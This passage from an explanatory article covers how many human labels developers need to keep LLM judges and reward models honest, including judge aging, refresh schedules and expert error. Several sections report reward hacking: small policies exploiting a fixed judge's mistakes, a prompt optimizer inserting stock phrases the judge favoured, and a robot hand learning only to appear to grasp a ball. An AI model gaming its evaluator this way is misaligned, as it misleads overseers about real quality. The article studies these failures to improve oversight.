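K is the KL divergence from the starting model, σ is the spread of true reward among responses, and p is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the log term, further optimization can't raise the limit and may reduce the true reward. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so with ten times as many labels, it is reasonable to choose among roughly ten times as many candidates. But going from 2,000 labels to 20,000 raises the limit by only 13% if p is 100%, and by 27% if p is 1%.

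These limits apply to pairs chosen without any information about their rewards, and the experiments took every pair from one unchanging model. Labels collected from a model as it improves could do better, as the gains from online updating suggest, but Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work. Their result is still a good reason to save some labels until training has started.

### Why old spot checks expire

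Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tracked judges' error rates while training two small Qwen policies on grade-school math problems. A policy earned a reward when a judge without an answer key accepted its answer. The judges stayed fixed throughout training, and Wang set each one's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted wrong answers, and the policy's accuracy on new problems.

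| Judge | Policy | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 0.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen, 3B | 0.5B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama, 8B | 0.5B | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.5B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen, 7B | 1.5B | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |

When Wang used the answer key as the reward instead, the larger policy gained about five points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain. Unlike the 2022 curves, the accuracy curves under the judges didn't clearly rise before they fell. The policies were exploiting mistakes that the judges had made from the beginning. In one answer that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

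With the 3-billion-parameter judge and the smaller policy, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose quickly, moving halfway from its starting value to 100% after about 26 steps, or some 1,650 sampled answers. Larger judges from the same family held up better, but judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families varied widely, so a judge still needs to be checked whatever its size.

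In the running example, the correction from spot checks adds nine points to the judge's 71% pass rate. Suppose training leaves the true share of acceptable answers at 80%, but the judge now passes half of the bad answers instead of 15%. Its pass rate rises to 78%, and adding the old correction gives 87%, so the developer sees a seven-point improvement even though the true share hasn't changed.

A hundred fresh expert labels would cost $1,000 and cover about 20 bad answers. The judge would have passed three of these before training and now passes about ten, a large enough change to show that the old correction no longer holds. The experts have to label answers from the current policy, so the developer must have kept some money back. Without these labels, the only evidence is the judge's own score, which Oh and colleagues found can rise while the model gets worse.

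The same thing can happen when a developer optimizes only the prompt, not the model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer rewrote a prompt so that every explanation opened with stock phrases the judge favored, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. In the same project, developers tuned a judge until it agreed with people on 80% of 15 items, but it agreed with them on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

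### How trained judges age

A judge can also become outdated when developers use it on newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted nine models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad math problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42–50%. They paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model and trained judges to pick the correct one, using about 70,000 pairs from one group or the other. A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

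Judges trained on the older models' answers scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the newer models' answers than on the older ones. Part of that drop probably isn't due to the judges' aging, because the same judges without any training also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower. The newer models' mistakes are apparently harder to spot.

A better measure of aging is how much a judge improves when trained on the newer answers. The table shows the accuracy of DPO-trained judges on the newer models' answers to unfamiliar questions.

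| Judge | Untrained | Trained on old answers | Trained on old, then new | Trained on new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 27.8% | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral, 8B | 29.1% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral, 24B | 38.0% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Retraining from scratch added four to seven points. The paper concludes that continuing to train the old judge on new answers largely removes the need to retrain from scratch, but its accuracy figures show that a gap of about four points remained for all three judges. The retrained judges did nearly as well on the older models' answers as the judges trained on those answers, and sometimes better, so a developer usually doesn't need to keep an old judge for older models.

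Most judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training, by as much as ten points, even when the answers came from familiar models. Refresh labels should therefore cover new prompts as well as new responses.

The study doesn't show how few labels would restore a judge's accuracy, because every refresh used the full training set. At the expert rate, 70,000 labels would cost $700,000. Singh and colleagues got their labels from answer keys, which developers don't have for most chat responses. On MMLU-Pro, with about 10,000 training pairs, retraining added only 1.3 to 4.4 points.

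### How often to refresh

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model during training. If α and β stay the same, splitting the distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, raises the final true score by

βd log k.

Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. Simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) showed similar diminishing returns, as over-optimization shrank with each round but the improvements began to level off after three. Asghari and colleagues note that shorter intervals between rounds help more but require more training.

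Old labels remain useful after the reward model is retrained on new ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system that retrains its reward model whenever a new batch of preference data arrives. Accuracy improved on the new batch and stayed about the same on earlier ones.

Refreshing labels is wasteful if the model has hardly changed. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), which trained models to predict their own behavior, fresh labels added 25–60% to the training time but brought no improvement, because after about 250 steps the model's responses were still too similar to the old ones. The training wasn't RLHF, but the same reasoning applies, so developers should refresh labels according to how much the policy has changed.

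KL divergence alone doesn't reliably show when a judge is failing, though. Wang's 3-billion-parameter judge reached a given level of failure at a divergence of 5 to 7 with the smaller policy, while the 7-billion-parameter judge reached the same level at about 14 to 16 with the larger policy. A small batch of fresh human labels, collected at regular intervals, measures the failure directly.

### When the expert is wrong

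All of this assumes that the fresh labels are correct, which is no longer safe for the hardest questions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each with a specialist's solution. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. The team had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, the model's answer was right in every case.

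As the AI judge improves, a larger share of its disagreements with experts are the experts' mistakes. Suppose experts are right on 90% of accept-or-reject questions, and their mistakes are independent of the judge's.

| Judge's true accuracy | Agreement with the expert | Disagreements where the expert is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 95% | 86% | 68% |
| 99% | 89% | 92% |

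A developer who overrules the 99%-accurate judge whenever an expert disagrees adds 11 errors for each one removed. Calibrating the judge to the expert's labels would also lower its confidence from 99% to 89%, even though the 99% was justified.

These experts' mistakes also distort measurement. If 95% of a model's answers are acceptable, the experts will accept only 86%, and the corrected estimates from earlier sections will converge to 86% however many labels the developer buys. An improvement from 95% to 99% would look like a rise from 86% to 89%. If the mistakes are random, though, they don't change the ranking of models.

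Raters' systematic mistakes don't average out, and training makes them worse. Gao and colleagues describe a second kind of over-optimization, in which the policy learns to satisfy the labels instead of the intent behind them. In their example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Studies with simulated raters can't detect this, because they define the simulated rater's choice as the truth.

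### More labels, better experts or AI help

One remedy is to ask several people about each item. If three independent experts are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time, but the same budget then covers only a third as many items.

For estimating an average, that is a bad trade. With B labels in total and k on each item, the variance of the estimate is

(kV_b + V_w) / B,

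where V_b is the variance of average opinion between items and V_w is the variance between people judging the same item. This is always smallest at k = 1. If the two variances are equal, as Chaganty and colleagues found for summary quality, a second label on every item raises the variance by half.

Experiments mostly favor spreading labels over many items rather than concentrating them on a few. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), one rating on each of n documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of half as many. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading labels did better at all 15 budgets tested.

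The exception is when the developer needs to know what people think of each item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) compared two models by how far their scores fell from human scores. With mean absolute error as the measure, extra ratings per item helped more than extra items, and even with 1,000 items the comparison needed at least 25 raters. With wins as the measure, extra items helped more. In simulated image-labeling tasks, however, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) showed clearly diminishing returns beyond six to eight raters.

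Repeating labels only where the expert and the judge disagree takes far fewer labels than repeating them on every item. If the expert is right 90% of the time and the judge 95%, they will disagree on about 14 of 100 items. Asking two more experts about each of those and taking the majority of the three experts uses 128 labels in total and leaves about 2.3 errors. Putting three experts on every item uses 300 labels and leaves 2.8. The calculation assumes independent mistakes, and rechecking disagreements would miss any errors that the expert and the judge share. It also makes the judge look more accurate than it is, so a developer who wants to measure the judge's accuracy should recheck a random sample of agreements too.

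Whether to pay for more expert raters depends on how accurate the ordinary ones are. By the earlier rule of thumb for random mistakes, a label from a rater who is right 99% of the time is worth 1.5 times as much as one from a rater who is right 90% of the time. But a label from a rater at 90% is worth 16 times as much as one from a rater at 60%. So on tasks where ordinary raters do little better than guess, a developer should buy far fewer labels and get them from specialists. This stops working when the raters are already among the best available, as TheoPhysEval's contributors were.

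AI assistance might make each expert more accurate. The same rule implies that raising accuracy from 80% to 90% would be worthwhile even if each label took up to 78% longer. There is little evidence on how long assisted labels take. *ACT as Human* (2025) used an AI critic to choose which AI labels people should review. With a perfect critic, people would review only the wrong labels, such as 15% of them for a judge that is 85% accurate. The real critic missed some errors, but adding a 10% buffer to that share nearly eliminated the resulting performance loss in trained models on four of six datasets. The paper reports how many items people reviewed, not how many hours they spent, so it doesn't show how much AI assistance gains per hour of expert time.

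Assistance is especially risky for spot checks. Suppose experts see the judge's verdict first and adopt it 30% of the time. In the running example, the measured gap shrinks from nine points to about six, and the estimate falls from 80% to 77%. Experts should therefore record their own verdict before seeing the judge's, and look at its reasoning only when the two differ.

### Disagreement that isn't error

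A strong objection to treating human disagreement as error at all is that preferences have no answer key apart from what people choose. If a developer asks people which of two poems they like, a 60–40 split doesn't mean that 40% of them were wrong, and a majority vote throws away the minority's preference. *Who and What?* (2026) takes this view, known as perspectivism, and supports collecting many annotations per item, while admitting that smaller research groups may not be able to afford them. It suggests studying existing datasets for patterns in who disagrees about what, then concentrating new labels on the items people disagree about.

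On this view, who answers matters more. People have habits that carry over from one item to the next, such as a low tolerance for rudeness, so 20 labels from one person are weaker evidence about a population than 20 labels from 20 people. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for such habits, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety.

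The objection holds for matters of taste, but not for physics. One way to tell the cases apart is to show labelers the argument for the other answer. The physicists revised their solutions once they saw the error, while someone who prefers short answers will probably still prefer them. Many labels mix the two. For example, a labeler who picks the better of two medical answers is judging both whether the dose is correct and whether the tone is reassuring. If the developer asks these as separate questions, a few specialists can check the dose and a larger, more varied group of patients can judge the tone.
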